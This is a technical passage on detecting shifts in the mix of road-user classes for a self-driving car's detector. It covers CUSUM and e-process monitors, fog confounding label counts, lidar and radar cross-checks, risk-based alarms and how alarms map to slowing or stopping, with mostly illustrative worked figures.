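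### A limit on the chance of any false alarm

Some designers would rather limit the chance that a false alarm ever happens. An e-process does this. It corresponds to a gambler who puts down a single euro at the start and never adds another, so when nothing has changed, the expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment someone chooses to look. Ville's inequality then gives

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

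With a threshold of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole life of the monitor, even if it checks after every track.

The drawback is a longer delay, which depends on when the mix changes. If the mix is already at 25% when the car sets off, the stake reaches 100 after about 175 tracks, or six minutes. If the change comes after an hour at the reference mix, the stake has already shrunk by a factor of e⁴² and takes another hour to recover.

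Shin and colleagues describe a compromise, which is to start new e-processes throughout the drive with smaller and smaller stakes that add up to at most one euro. For example, the process that starts in minute j could get 1/(j(j + 1)) euros, which is a half, then a sixth, then a twelfth. This keeps the 1% limit, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change:

| Detector (illustrative, change to 25% pedestrians) | Guarantee | Delay if the change comes after 1 hour | After 8 hours |
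|---|---|---|---|
| One e-process, threshold 100 | At most 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 59 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| New e-process each minute, shrinking stakes, threshold 100 | The same | 16 minutes | 21 minutes |
| CUSUM, threshold 10,000 | At least 10,000 tracks between false alarms on average | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) also point out in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* that quick detection requires tolerating an occasional false alarm. For a car that drives for years, the average run length is usually the better target. The stricter guarantee makes more sense for a test with a definite start, such as a company's first month in a new city.

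E-processes can also check the kind of correction described in the previous section. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses one to test whether newly labelled outcomes support a proposed new mix. Annotators can look at the result after every batch and stop when the evidence is strong enough, without deciding in advance how many tracks to label.

### When the size of the change is unknown

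The scores of 0.457 and −0.110 assume that the new share is 25%. If the actual share is unknown, we can run several detectors tuned to different shares, such as 20%, 25%, 35% and 45%, and average their values (before taking logarithms). Shin and colleagues show that the average keeps the same guarantee. With four detectors, the one tuned to the actual share has to reach 40,000 instead of 10,000, which adds ln(4) / 0.0264 ≈ 53 tracks. Evans and G'Sell also average, but over a whole range of new shares. On records of patients tested for dengue fever, their version detected a change in the disease's frequency better than other methods that don't need to know the new share.

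Another remedy is to learn the size of the bet. Let X be 1 for a pedestrian label and 0 for any other. Each track multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(X − 0.152),

where λ sets how much of the stake is at risk. At the reference mix X averages 0.152, so the average factor is 1 for every λ, provided that the monitor chooses λ before it has the track's label. With λ = 0.683 the factors are 1.579 and 0.896, so the CUSUM above is the special case of a gambler who always bets the same fraction. A betting detector instead adjusts λ to the recent tracks. Starting a new stake at every track takes care of the unknown time of the change.

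*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) sets the bet to λ = d / (v + d²), where d is the average recent excess and v is the recent variance. Once the monitor has measured a label share of 24%, λ is 0.46 and the stake's logarithm grows by 0.0240 per track, only 9% slower than at the ideal bet. The main delay is the time the monitor needs to measure d.

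### When the reference itself is uncertain

All of these guarantees assume that 15.2% is exactly right. Tenzer and colleagues prove that, for their betting test, an inexact reference raises the false-alarm probability by at most the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of all the data so far. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event, and it grows as data accumulate. If the true label share is 15.7%, the distance is about 0.17 after 1,000 tracks and 0.51 after 10,000, which makes the bound useless. Small errors in the reference therefore matter more for a monitor that runs all day than for a single window.

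The sound remedy is to use the accepted band from the section on testing one window. The null hypothesis becomes "at most 19.6% pedestrian labels", and the multiplier is 1 + λ(X − 0.196) with λ above zero. Its average is at most 1 for every share in the band, so the guarantee holds even if the mix drifts within the band. Detection takes longer, however. A change to 25% pedestrians now takes about 1,600 tracks, or 53 minutes, to detect, though a change to 35% takes only about 190 tracks. Shin and colleagues test a basketball team's results in this way, with "loses by at least one point on average" as the null hypothesis and an average lead of more than one point as the change to detect. They don't assume that every game has the same distribution, which also suits a street, where the class mix is never quite constant.

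A car can also detect a change without a reference mix. Shekhar and Ramdas compute one confidence interval forwards from the start of the data and another backwards from the latest observation, each valid at all times at once, and raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap. If each interval has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α). *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) addresses the same problem with e-processes. But without a reference, the car has to estimate both mixes from the data, which takes longer. With Shekhar and Ramdas's general-purpose interval, adapted to yes-or-no data, and 10,000 tracks before the change, detecting 25% pedestrians takes about 2,200 tracks instead of 350. A car that starts its trip in a street that has already changed also has no data from before the change to compare with.

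### Experiments on streams of images and text

In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues built a monitor on the idea that old and new data are indistinguishable if nothing has changed. The monitor draws one new image and one old image at random, and a small neural network predicts which is newer. Without a shift, the network is right half the time, however well it is trained. Each correct prediction multiplies a running value by 1.46 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, so without a shift the value averages 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the value reaches 100, and by the same argument as for e-processes, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The network keeps training on new images as they arrive, while the old images come from a set the researchers held back.

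They tested it in a flight simulator, on an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. Each taxiing run counted as one step and contributed one of its roughly 30 images. The original data came from mornings and afternoons, and the new data moved gradually from evening into night. These are the results over 100 trials with the shift and 300 without:

| Method | Average steps to alarm | Missed shifts in 100 trials | False alarms in 300 trials |
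|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0 | 2 |
| Earlier betting method on raw images | 161.18 | 34 | 2 |
| Earlier betting method on a network's features | 37.44 | 1 | 1 |

Since reaching 100 takes at least 13 correct guesses in a row, an average of 14.45 means the network was almost never wrong. In a second test, with a camera knocked out of position, the alarm came after 21.8 runs on average.

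Both are changes in appearance, and a changed class mix would be far harder for this monitor to detect. Suppose each sample is a single road user and pedestrians go from 15% to 25%. Even a network that recognises every class can guess correctly only 55% of the time, because most pairs contain two cars. The running value shrinks unless more than 62% of guesses are correct, so the monitor would almost always miss the change. Smaller bets would fix that, but the monitor would still need about 900 pairs. Whole images of busy streets hold more information than single tracks, but counting labels directly is still simpler.

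In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) present a monitor for changes that nobody has described in advance. At each step, the monitor estimates when the stream may have changed and trains a classifier to separate the items before that point from those after it. It then bets that the next item will look like the later ones. The return on the bet is the classifier's output for the new item minus its average output on a fixed calibration set from before the change. They prove that the average run length reaches its target as the calibration set grows, and in their experiments a calibration set of 30 items was enough.

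The researchers changed how often restaurant reviews mentioned ambience (from 52% to 88%) and how often photographs of birds showed a yellow bill (17% to 64%) or a white crown (30% to 95%). They also monitored AI-written clinical notes around a known software update. They ran the monitors that used a language model 30 times and the others 100 times. Monitors that learned what to bet on were generally faster than those with a fixed measure of change. For the reviews, the fastest monitor used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. A fixed monitor aimed at ambience was slow because its few sample sentences described the change poorly. For the clinical notes, where the update changed the whole structure, betting on general text features worked better than asking questions.

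The review and bird experiments resemble label shift because the share of an attribute changes, but the changes are much larger than 15% to 25%. A CUSUM that could observe bill colour directly, and knew both shares, would need only about 17 photographs to detect the change at a threshold of 10,000. Most of the difficulty is in finding which attribute has changed. A car's detector already outputs the classes, so a class-mix monitor would gain little from this search. The search is more useful for changes that the list of classes doesn't cover.

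A calibration set of 30 tracks is also far too small to estimate the mix of road users. If 15.2% of tracks are labeled as pedestrians, a share estimated from 30 tracks has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. If that estimate came out at 12%, a monitor that learned to bet on pedestrians would accumulate evidence of a change even in ordinary traffic and raise a false alarm after about 2,000 tracks.

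### What clustered tracks do to the guarantees

For the bet to be fair, its average factor must be at most 1 given everything the monitor has already observed. Clustered tracks violate this condition. If tracks in the same scene have a correlation of 0.2, a pedestrian label raises the chance that the next label is also "pedestrian" from 15.2% to about 32%, which makes the average factor for the next track 1.12.

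This correlation makes false alarms much more frequent. In ten-track scenes with a design effect of 2.8, where the share of pedestrians varies between scenes according to a beta distribution, the CUSUM's average run length falls from around half a million tracks to a few thousand. At 100 tracks a minute, that is less than an hour. An e-process with a threshold of 100 may have about a 20% chance of raising a false alarm, instead of 1%.

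One solution is to bet on whole scenes by adding up the ten scores in each scene and multiplying the total by 0.34, which brings the average factor back to 1. Scenes are nearly independent, so a threshold of 9.21 now guarantees an average of at least 10,000 scenes between false alarms. The delay is about 1,030 tracks, or ten minutes at 100 tracks a minute, so the correction adds hardly any delay compared with the 12 minutes above, which already allowed for the lower information.

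The factor of 0.34 comes from an assumed pattern of clustering, so engineers need to compute it from their own recordings. Bounds that assume less are more pessimistic. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) shows that when observations up to q steps apart may depend on each other, the variance term in its error bound grows by a factor of q + 1. For ten-track scenes that factor is 10, while the actual design effect is 2.8. Overlapping windows also increase the variance term. If each value is computed from the last g observations, the factor is g even when the observations are independent.

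If an engineer simulates the detector on recordings with single tracks shuffled, it will look more reliable than it is, because the shuffling separates road users who appear together, such as those in families or queues. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists shuffling single observations as a common mistake with dependent data and recommends resampling in blocks. For a car, the blocks are whole scenes or stretches of road.

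Recency prediction avoids the problem by using one image per taxiing run. Luo and colleagues explain that several unusual images from one run may be no stronger evidence of a shift than one. A car could likewise use one track from each 200-metre block, but would then discard most of its data.

A third approach is to predict each observation from the previous ones and monitor only the prediction errors. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) handles series whose neighbouring values are correlated and cites similar methods from the 1990s. The tracking monitor of Monroy Muñoz and colleagues also takes the past into account. Its null hypothesis is that, given all earlier frames, the expected tracking quality is at least a set minimum. Successive frames can therefore be similar to any degree, as long as this holds.

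The test of the monitor used 50 videos from each of four collections, with 50 noisy copies of every video. At a threshold of 10, false alarms stayed below the guaranteed limit of 10%. Average delays ranged from about one second in one collection to six in another. These tests measured tracking quality against hand-drawn boxes, which a car doesn't have. With the tracker's own confidence instead, the monitor was more erratic, and in one video a confidence measure stayed high after the tracker had lost its target. A class-mix monitor that predicts from the past will soon treat a new mix of road users as normal if its predictions adapt quickly.

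### Gradual and recurring changes

A gradual change triggers the alarm late. Suppose the share of pedestrians rises steadily from 15% to 25% over an hour. The CUSUM starts to climb only when the share passes 19.7%, after 28 minutes, and reaches the threshold after about 55 minutes, when the share is 24%. Averaging the CUSUM with a detector tuned to a smaller change helps somewhat.

A reference that updates from recent driving can hide a slow change. If the share rises by one percentage point an hour and the reference is the average of the last hour, the two never differ by more than about half a point. The reference should therefore stay fixed until engineers have checked the detector's errors on the new mix. Recency prediction keeps its original images as a fixed reference, so slow changes add up. In a laboratory test with a floating robot that steered by a visual target, Luo and colleagues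 covered the target with one more white strip after every run. The alarm came at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30.

Short changes may never trigger an alarm. Five minutes at 25% pedestrians add about 4 to the sum, which falls back to zero within six minutes of ordinary traffic. If the change lasts, a CUSUM that restarts at zero after each alarm raises another about every 12 minutes. The monitor can detect the return to normal by running a second CUSUM with the signs reversed, so that a pedestrian label subtracts 0.457 and any other label adds 0.110. With the same threshold, the second CUSUM signals about 390 tracks, or 13 minutes, after the street has returned to 15% pedestrians.

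The reference should account for changes that recur on a schedule. Outside the school in the afternoon, pedestrians make up 45% of tracks and the normal share of pedestrian labels is 41.6%, so the monitor should score each label against that figure instead of 15.2%. The running sum can continue from one street to the next because the guarantee requires only that each bet be fair, even if the reference changes between tracks.

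For changes that recur without a schedule, the monitor can base the size of its bet on recent data only. When Monroy Muñoz and colleagues let their monitor learn from the last few seconds instead of the whole video, it generally reacted faster, and false alarms stayed near or below the target. The window affected only how the monitor chose its next bet, and the accumulated evidence was kept. A single e-process therefore still carries its losses from a long quiet period into the next change. For a car that meets many changes in a day, a CUSUM that restarts at zero is the better choice.

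## Finding out what an alarm means

When a monitor that counts labels shows that pedestrian labels have become rarer, there may be fewer people on the street, or the detector may have started to miss them. The matrix formula for estimating the new mix assumes that each class still looks the same, which isn't true in fog.

### Two streets in fog

Suppose that fog lowers the share of pedestrians labelled correctly from 90% to 60%, while the detector still labels 2% of cars as pedestrians (illustrative figures, as before). On a street where pedestrians are still 15% of tracks, the share of pedestrian labels is

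0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 2% = 10.7%.

The monitor still uses the confusion matrix from clear weather, so it infers a pedestrian share of

(0.107 − 0.02) / 0.88 ≈ 9.9%.

From that mix it calculates an average error of 2.8%, down from 3.2%, which makes the street look safer, but the true error is 7.7%. A two-sided test on 280 tracks would raise an alarm about the shortage of pedestrians in roughly a third of windows, but a one-sided test for too many pedestrians would not.

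Now suppose that the same fog covers a street where pedestrians really have risen to 25%. As in the earlier dusk example, the two changes largely cancel out. The share of pedestrian labels is

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 2% = 16.5%,

and the inferred share of pedestrians is also about 16.5%. The two-sided test raises an alarm in only about 3% of windows. The CUSUM keeps falling back to zero, and in this fog it would start to climb only once pedestrians passed 30%.

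| Street (illustrative) | True pedestrian share | Inferred share | Error the monitor calculates | True error | Pedestrians labelled as cars, per 1,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, usual mix | 15% | 15% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 15 |
| Clear, more pedestrians | 25% | 25% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 25 |
| Fog, usual mix | 15% | 9.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% | 60 |
| Fog, more pedestrians | 25% | 16.5% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 100 |

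The two foggy streets are the strongest objection to using a class-mix monitor alone, because its output is most reassuring where the detector performs worst. Correcting the scores would cause further errors. With an inferred pedestrian share of 9.9%, a pedestrian score of 0.60 drops to 0.48 and the label changes to "car". Correcting pedestrian scores only upwards prevents this, but it doesn't restore the people the detector has already mislabelled.

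Fog can also make the detector miss people altogether. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports that as fog thickened, recall (the share of targets detected) fell much more sharply than precision (the share of detections that are correct). The targets were drones, but a detector that missed pedestrians in fog would make the monitor underestimate their share. If it found all the cars but only two thirds of the pedestrians, and labelled those it found as accurately as in clear weather, the monitor would estimate 10.5% pedestrians instead of 15%.

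The 60% in the example is invented, and engineers need to measure the real figure for their own detector. They can't get it from *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), which simulates 666 driving scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog but annotates only four-wheeled vehicles.

### Why more counting doesn't help

The label count gives one equation with two unknowns. If π is the true share of pedestrians and r is the share of them that the detector labels correctly, 16.5% pedestrian labels means that

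π × (r − 0.02) = 0.145.

A street with 16.5% pedestrians and r = 90% satisfies this, and so do 20% with r = 74.5% and 25% with r = 60%. A longer window measures the 16.5% more precisely but cannot distinguish between these cases.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that nobody can estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assuming something about how the data have changed, and that a method suited to one kind of change may fail under another. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that checking such assumptions requires labels from the new data.

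Lipton and colleagues prove that if the data have not changed, the distribution of predicted labels can't change either. So a real change in the label counts shows that something has changed, though it may be the street, the weather or the camera. Something may also have changed even if the counts have not.

### Comparing image features

Fog changes the images themselves, so software can look for it there. Lipton and colleagues propose a check on the label shift assumption that uses numerical features of the images. It weights each class's reference images by the estimated change in that class's share, then compares their average features with those of images from the road. Under label shift, the two averages should differ only by sampling error. Suppose contrast averages 60 for cars and 40 for pedestrians in clear air. If the estimated share of pedestrians is 9.9%, the overall average should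 be about 58. If the average measured on the road is 30, no mix of cars and pedestrians can explain it, and the monitor should not use the estimate.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* tested feature checks on driving images. Large pretrained networks converted each image into a list of features, and a second model learned which combinations are common in normal driving. The threshold let 95% of normal images pass. These are the shares of altered images that also passed as normal, for the image encoders of CLIP and of Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from text descriptions:

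| Condition | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% |
| Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |

A feature check can reliably detect dense fog, but it misses many images with light fog or real rain. Averaging over more frames helps only partly, since all frames from the same drizzle look alike. The check also flags 5% of normal images, so a single flagged frame is weak evidence that conditions have changed.

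The same study used the features to filter images of Indian roads for networks that assign a class to every pixel and had been trained on European roads. One network's mean intersection over union, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the predicted regions match the true ones, was 43.58 on all the images and 49.38 on the quarter that looked most familiar. The network therefore made more errors on unfamiliar images, but raising its score by about six points required discarding three quarters of the images, which a moving car can't do.

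A crowd changes the features of a whole image even in perfect weather, so engineers can't tell from an unusual score alone whether the cause is fog or a real change in the mix of road users. They can reduce this problem by instead taking features from the road surface and buildings, which look the same however many people are about. But this check can't rule out a change that affects only one class, such as pedestrians under umbrellas.

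### Comparing camera, lidar and radar

A second sensor can reveal people the camera's detector missed. The driving system *AutoAgent0* (2026) has an optional module that compares detections with lidar data from the same moment. It looks for detected objects with too few lidar points on them, and for clusters of lidar points above the ground that match no detection. The module collects these mismatches over a sliding time window, then uses a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text together) to check the marked spot in the camera image. It does not treat a mismatch alone as proof that either sensor is wrong.

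For a class-mix monitor, the useful number is how many unexplained clusters the car meets per kilometre, meaning lidar clusters with no matching camera detection. If fog hides a third of the pedestrians from the camera's detector, 50 of every 1,000 road users on the usual street could leave such a cluster. A pedestrian labelled as a car leaves no unexplained cluster, because the detector still reports an object at that spot. Software can catch some of these labelling mistakes by checking size, since a "car" half a metre wide is probably a person.

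Fog also weakens lidar returns, and droplets near the sensor produce false ones. In the model that Panwar and colleagues use, the strength of a return is multiplied by exp(−2αR), where R is the distance, α measures the density of the fog, and the 2 accounts for the pulse crossing the fog twice. At a visibility of 50 metres α is 0.06, so the return from a person 25 metres away has about 5% of its clear-air strength. Missing lidar points are therefore weak evidence that nobody is there, and *AutoAgent0* likewise doesn't count invalid lidar data as evidence of absence.

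Radar is more independent, because its wavelength of about 4 millimetres is far larger than a fog droplet. Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar to camera and lidar improved detection at every fog density. But they did not add fog to the simulated radar data, and they tested only vehicles, which reflect radar better than people do.

When sensors disagree, it may not be clear which one is right. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about camera and radar, and suggests also checking which sensor's output fits predictions from earlier moments. Agreement doesn't prove that the sensors are right, since camera and lidar may both miss a person in fog.

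A monitor can also look for missed objects without a second sensor. *TRIM* (2026) analyses a lidar detector's internal activity over several frames for signs that the detector is missing something. On nuScenes, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one frame at a time.

### Using the map, the clock and other cars

Context can make one cause much more plausible than another. A rise in pedestrian labels beside a stadium at the end of a match probably reflects a real increase in pedestrians. A fall in pedestrian labels on a shopping street at noon, during a fog warning, is probably due at least partly to detector error.

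Other cars in the fleet provide a stronger comparison. If every car on one street reports the change and cars elsewhere don't, the cause is likely local. If cars across the whole city report it at once, engineers should suspect the weather or a software update. If one car reports it and others on the same street don't, the fault is probably in that car. Hodge and colleagues list faults that change the inputs this way, including cameras that produce blurred images and worn mounts that let sensors vibrate.

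Context can't separate causes that occur together. Rain, for example, empties the pavements and also makes the remaining people harder to detect. Panwar and colleagues note that real fog comes mixed with changes in lighting and traffic, which is why they simulated fog.

### Checking a sample by hand

Human labeling is the only check that measures π and r separately. A random sample of about 130 independent tracks is usually enough to detect a large drop in r. About 20 of those tracks will be pedestrians. If the detector still labels 90% of pedestrians correctly, it will get about 18 of them right, and if fog has lowered the figure to 60%, about 12. An engineer who treats 15 or fewer correct as a sign of trouble will be wrong about 4% of the time when nothing has changed, and will detect the drop to 60% about 95% of the time. The same sample gives the share of pedestrians only to within about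 six percentage points.

The sample has to include tracks with every predicted label, because the pedestrians in question are among the tracks labeled "car". Precise figures require many more annotated tracks. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that the number of annotations needed per class grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many. For rare classes, annotators also have to find the examples. If cyclists are 1% of tracks, annotators have to go through about 2,000 tracks to find 20.

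With some labelled road data, engineers can also run the tests in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022), which include separate tests for changes in the class mix and in the appearance of each class. The test statistics are comparable, so engineers can see which change is larger. On the foggy street with 25% pedestrians, both tests should find a change if the sample is large enough.

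Hand labels arrive hours or days after the drive, too late to help the car that raised the alarm. Annotators need the full recordings, preferably including lidar and radar, to find people the car didn't track. They may still miss someone whom fog hid from every sensor.

### Whether the change does harm

Even a real change in the mix can be harmless, as the section on testing one window explained. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should therefore depend on whether errors have increased, not on whether the change is a label shift or a covariate shift. They propose testing the risk, which is the average of whatever measure of error the engineer chooses. The null hypothesis is

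risk on the road ≤ risk on the validation data + tolerance.

The monitor computes an upper confidence limit for the validation risk and a lower one for the road risk. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. Like an e-process, the lower limit stays valid no matter how often the monitor checks it.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, the risk limit in the running example is 4.2%. Clear weather with 25% pedestrians gives a risk of 4.0%, so the test would treat that change as harmless. Fog with the usual mix of road users gives 7.7%. If the validation risk is known exactly and the monitor bets optimally, it needs about 370 labelled tracks to detect the increase in fog at a 1% false-alarm probability.

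Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested their method on CIFAR-10 photographs with three levels of artificial fog. The classifier gave each image a set of possible labels, and it made an error when the set left out the right one. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the densest fog was consistently harmful. On handwritten digits, shifting the image sideways did the most damage, although people would hardly notice the shift. How bad an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much it will harm a network.

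When driving conditions vary, the method tests the average risk since monitoring began, so it can miss a recent rise. Seven hours at 3.2% risk and one hour of fog at 7.7%, with equal numbers of labels per hour, average only 3.8%, which is still below the limit. Starting new tests throughout the drive solves this, but the guarantee then covers only the average run length.

The system also has to find out why the risk has risen, because the right response depends on the cause. When there are more pedestrians in clear weather, it should correct the detector's scores, but in fog the same correction can make the detector worse. *WATCH* (2025) is designed to adapt to harmless changes in the inputs, raise an alarm at harmful changes, and then attribute those to either the inputs or a changed relation between inputs and labels. Label shift also alters that relation, so *WATCH* would probably not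 single out a changed class mix as the cause.

### Getting by with fewer labels

The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needs true labels, which a car doesn't have while driving. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce that need by letting another network label most of the data. A small set of true labels then corrects the network's bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

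risk according to the network's labels + (true risk − risk according to the network's labels),

where the first term comes from the unlabelled data and the bracket from the labelled sample. Suppose that the network's labels imply an error of 6.0% on the unlabelled tracks. On the labelled sample they imply 5.8%, while the true labels give 7.5%. The corrected estimate is then 6.0% + 1.7% = 7.7%. A poor network makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

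In one experiment, the noise in CIFAR-10 images kept increasing, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The running risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at around step 760, compared with 800 for the method that used only the true labels. A third method, which used no true labels, never raised an alarm. When the monitored network provided the extra labels itself, the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790.

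The method therefore shortened the delay from 200 steps to 160 and saved about 40 labels out of 800. Better networks helped more when the researchers monitored a question-answering language model, where the alarm came at step 450 with the strongest labelling model and at step 509 with the weakest. They allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, far more than the 1% in the running example, and did not test the method on driving. For a fleet, a large network in a data centre could provide the extra labels and could use later frames in which a distant shape has come close enough to identify.

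### Giving worse mistakes more weight

The average error treats a van labelled as a truck the same as a pedestrian labelled as a car. The risk test works with any bounded measure of error, so engineers can assign each mistake a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose that missing a pedestrian or labelling one as a car costs 1, labelling a car as a pedestrian costs 0.05, and labelling a van as a truck costs 0.01. With only cars and pedestrians, and no missed objects, this gives:

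| Street (illustrative) | Average error | Cost per 1,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, 5% pedestrians | 2.4% | 6 |
| Clear, 15% pedestrians | 3.2% | 16 |
| Clear, 25% pedestrians | 4.0% | 26 |
| Fog, 15% pedestrians | 7.7% | 61 |
| Fog, 25% pedestrians | 11.5% | 101 |

Podkopaev and Ramdas also give a version of the test with a relative tolerance. The engineers might accept an increase of 30%. A rise in the share of pedestrians from 15% to 25% in clear weather is then harmless by average error, which rises by 25%, but harmful by weighted error, which rises by more than 60%. Weighted error counts a mislabelled pedestrian far more than a mislabelled van, so the two measures can also move in opposite directions. If mislabelled vans fall from 20 to 5 per 1,000 tracks and mislabelled pedestrians rise from 15 to 25, the number of errors falls from 35 to 30 while the weighted error rises from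 about 15 to 25.

Weighting errors by severity doesn't make moderate changes easy to confirm. At a 1% false-alarm probability and under the same ideal assumptions as before, the test needs roughly 7,500 labelled tracks to show that a mix with 25% pedestrians in clear weather exceeds the 30% tolerance. It needs only about 170 to show the same for fog with the usual mix. Choosing the weights is a safety judgement, which the company should make and record before it looks at the results. It may also want the weights to depend on position, since an error about a pedestrian in the car's path matters more than an error about one behind a fence.

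### From the pattern to the next check

Each pattern below suggests a likely cause, but several causes can be present at once.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| More pedestrian labels, normal image features, other cars on the street agree | More pedestrians on the street | Estimate the new mix and its cost, then label a sample |
| Fewer pedestrian labels, normal image features, no extra unexplained lidar clusters | Fewer pedestrians on the street | Confirm at the next routine labelling |
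| Fewer pedestrian labels, unusual image features | The detector is missing or mislabelling people | Set the estimated mix aside, compare lidar and radar, label about 130 tracks |
| Normal label counts, unusual image features | Harmless change in appearance, or fog that hides a rise in pedestrians | Compare lidar and radar, then label a sample |
| More pedestrian tracks, but no more objects in lidar or radar | False detections, or a tracker that counts people twice | Review the tracks against the recordings |
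| One car differs from others on the same street | Dirty lens, loose mount or another fault in that car | Inspect its sensors and software version |
| Many cars in different districts change at once | Weather or a software update | Check weather records and the update log |

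## Connecting the alarm to slowing, handing over or stopping

In the running example, a class-mix alarm comes about 12 minutes after the mix changes, by which time the car has driven six kilometres among more pedestrians than usual. Braking hard at that point gains almost nothing, and a car standing still in a live lane is a hazard. The response to most class-mix alarms should therefore be mild, such as driving more slowly. Stronger responses must still be available, because fog that hides people from the detector can also cause an alarm.

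### The responses, from mildest to strongest

The times in this table are rough and illustrative.

| Response | Protects against | Time to take effect | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and report | The same change catching other cars later | Hours or days | Nothing on the road, but the car drives on as before |
| Lower speed, wider gaps | Recognising a person too late | 3 to 6 seconds | Risky overtaking, rear-end collisions, cars cutting in |
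| Restricted routes | Driving where the detector makes too many errors | Minutes, or from the next trip | Detours, districts without service |
| Remote assistance | A doubtful scene that a person can judge at a glance | Seconds, or much longer if many cars ask at once | A blocked junction while the car waits |
| Request that a human take over | Errors of the automated system as a whole | 10 seconds or more | A distracted driver in a difficult spot |
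| Minimal risk condition | Driving on with perception that nobody can trust | 10 seconds to several minutes | Rear-end collisions, blocked emergency vehicles, stranded passengers |

Every alarm should at least produce a log entry with the label counts, the reference mix the monitor used, the image-feature scores and the raw recordings.

Restricting routes suits label shift particularly well because the change is often local. For example, a car can avoid a stadium crowd by staying off the surrounding streets for an hour, and one car's alarm can keep the rest of the fleet away.

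Regulators can also restrict driverless cars, as California did on freeways in November 2026 after some had driven into construction zones. No class-mix monitor triggered this restriction, Waymo's difficulties in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, or the Cruise pullover of October 2023. These cases are evidence of what cars do once something has gone wrong, and in the construction zones the cars were not cautious enough. Traffic cones were a nuisance in the class mix because they changed it at every roadworks, but a separate count of cones per kilometre would be a simple signal to slow down there.

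### What slowing down buys

A car that travels at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes at a deceleration a needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. With a reaction time of half a second (illustrative), this gives:

| | 50 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking starts | 6.9 m | 4.2 m |
| Braking distance, dry road (7 m/s²) | 13.8 m | 5.0 m |
| Stopping distance, dry road | 20.7 m | 9.1 m |
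| Stopping distance, wet road (4 m/s²) | 31.1 m | 12.8 m |

If a person steps out 15 metres ahead on a dry road, the slower car stops almost six metres short of them, while the faster car is still travelling at 32 km/h when it reaches them.

Slowing also gives the detector more time to correct a wrong label. Suppose it first detects a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and labels them as a car. The detector must correct the label within 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h, or 3.7 seconds at 30 km/h, for the vehicle to stop in time. At those deadlines, the pedestrian is 21 metres away from the faster vehicle but only nine metres from the slower one, where they appear more than twice as tall in the image.

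In the running example, the number of pedestrians labelled as cars rises from 15 to 25 per 1,000 tracks. Slowing to 30 km/h makes up for this increase if the detector corrects 40% of those 25 labels in the extra 2.3 seconds. Engineers can test whether it does by checking their recordings for how far away each pedestrian was when the label became right and stayed that way. They shouldn't treat the 23 extra frames as 23 independent chances to correct the label.

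Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h adds 48 seconds to every kilometre, and the drivers behind have to respond to the slower car. A gentle deceleration of 1 m/s² gives them time to react and still reaches 30 km/h in under six seconds. Braking harder would save only a few of those seconds, so there is no reason to do it when the alarm took 12 minutes to arrive.

### When to enter and leave the cautious state

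A single threshold makes the car switch back and forth between normal and cautious driving. Suppose it drives cautiously whenever a window of 280 independent tracks has 55 or more pedestrian labels, the edge of the accepted band. On a street right at that edge, about half of all windows reach the threshold. The car then changes speed about every 19 minutes with separate windows, and more often with overlapping ones.

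Separate entry and exit thresholds prevent most of this. The car could enter the cautious state at 64 labels, the threshold that allows a 10% false-alarm rate at the edge of the band, and leave it at 47 or fewer:

| True share of pedestrians (illustrative) | Windows that trigger caution | Windows that would end it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 79% |
| 20% | 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 70% | 0.3% |

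A minimum dwell time is also necessary. Since the window takes just over nine minutes to refill, ten minutes is a natural minimum.

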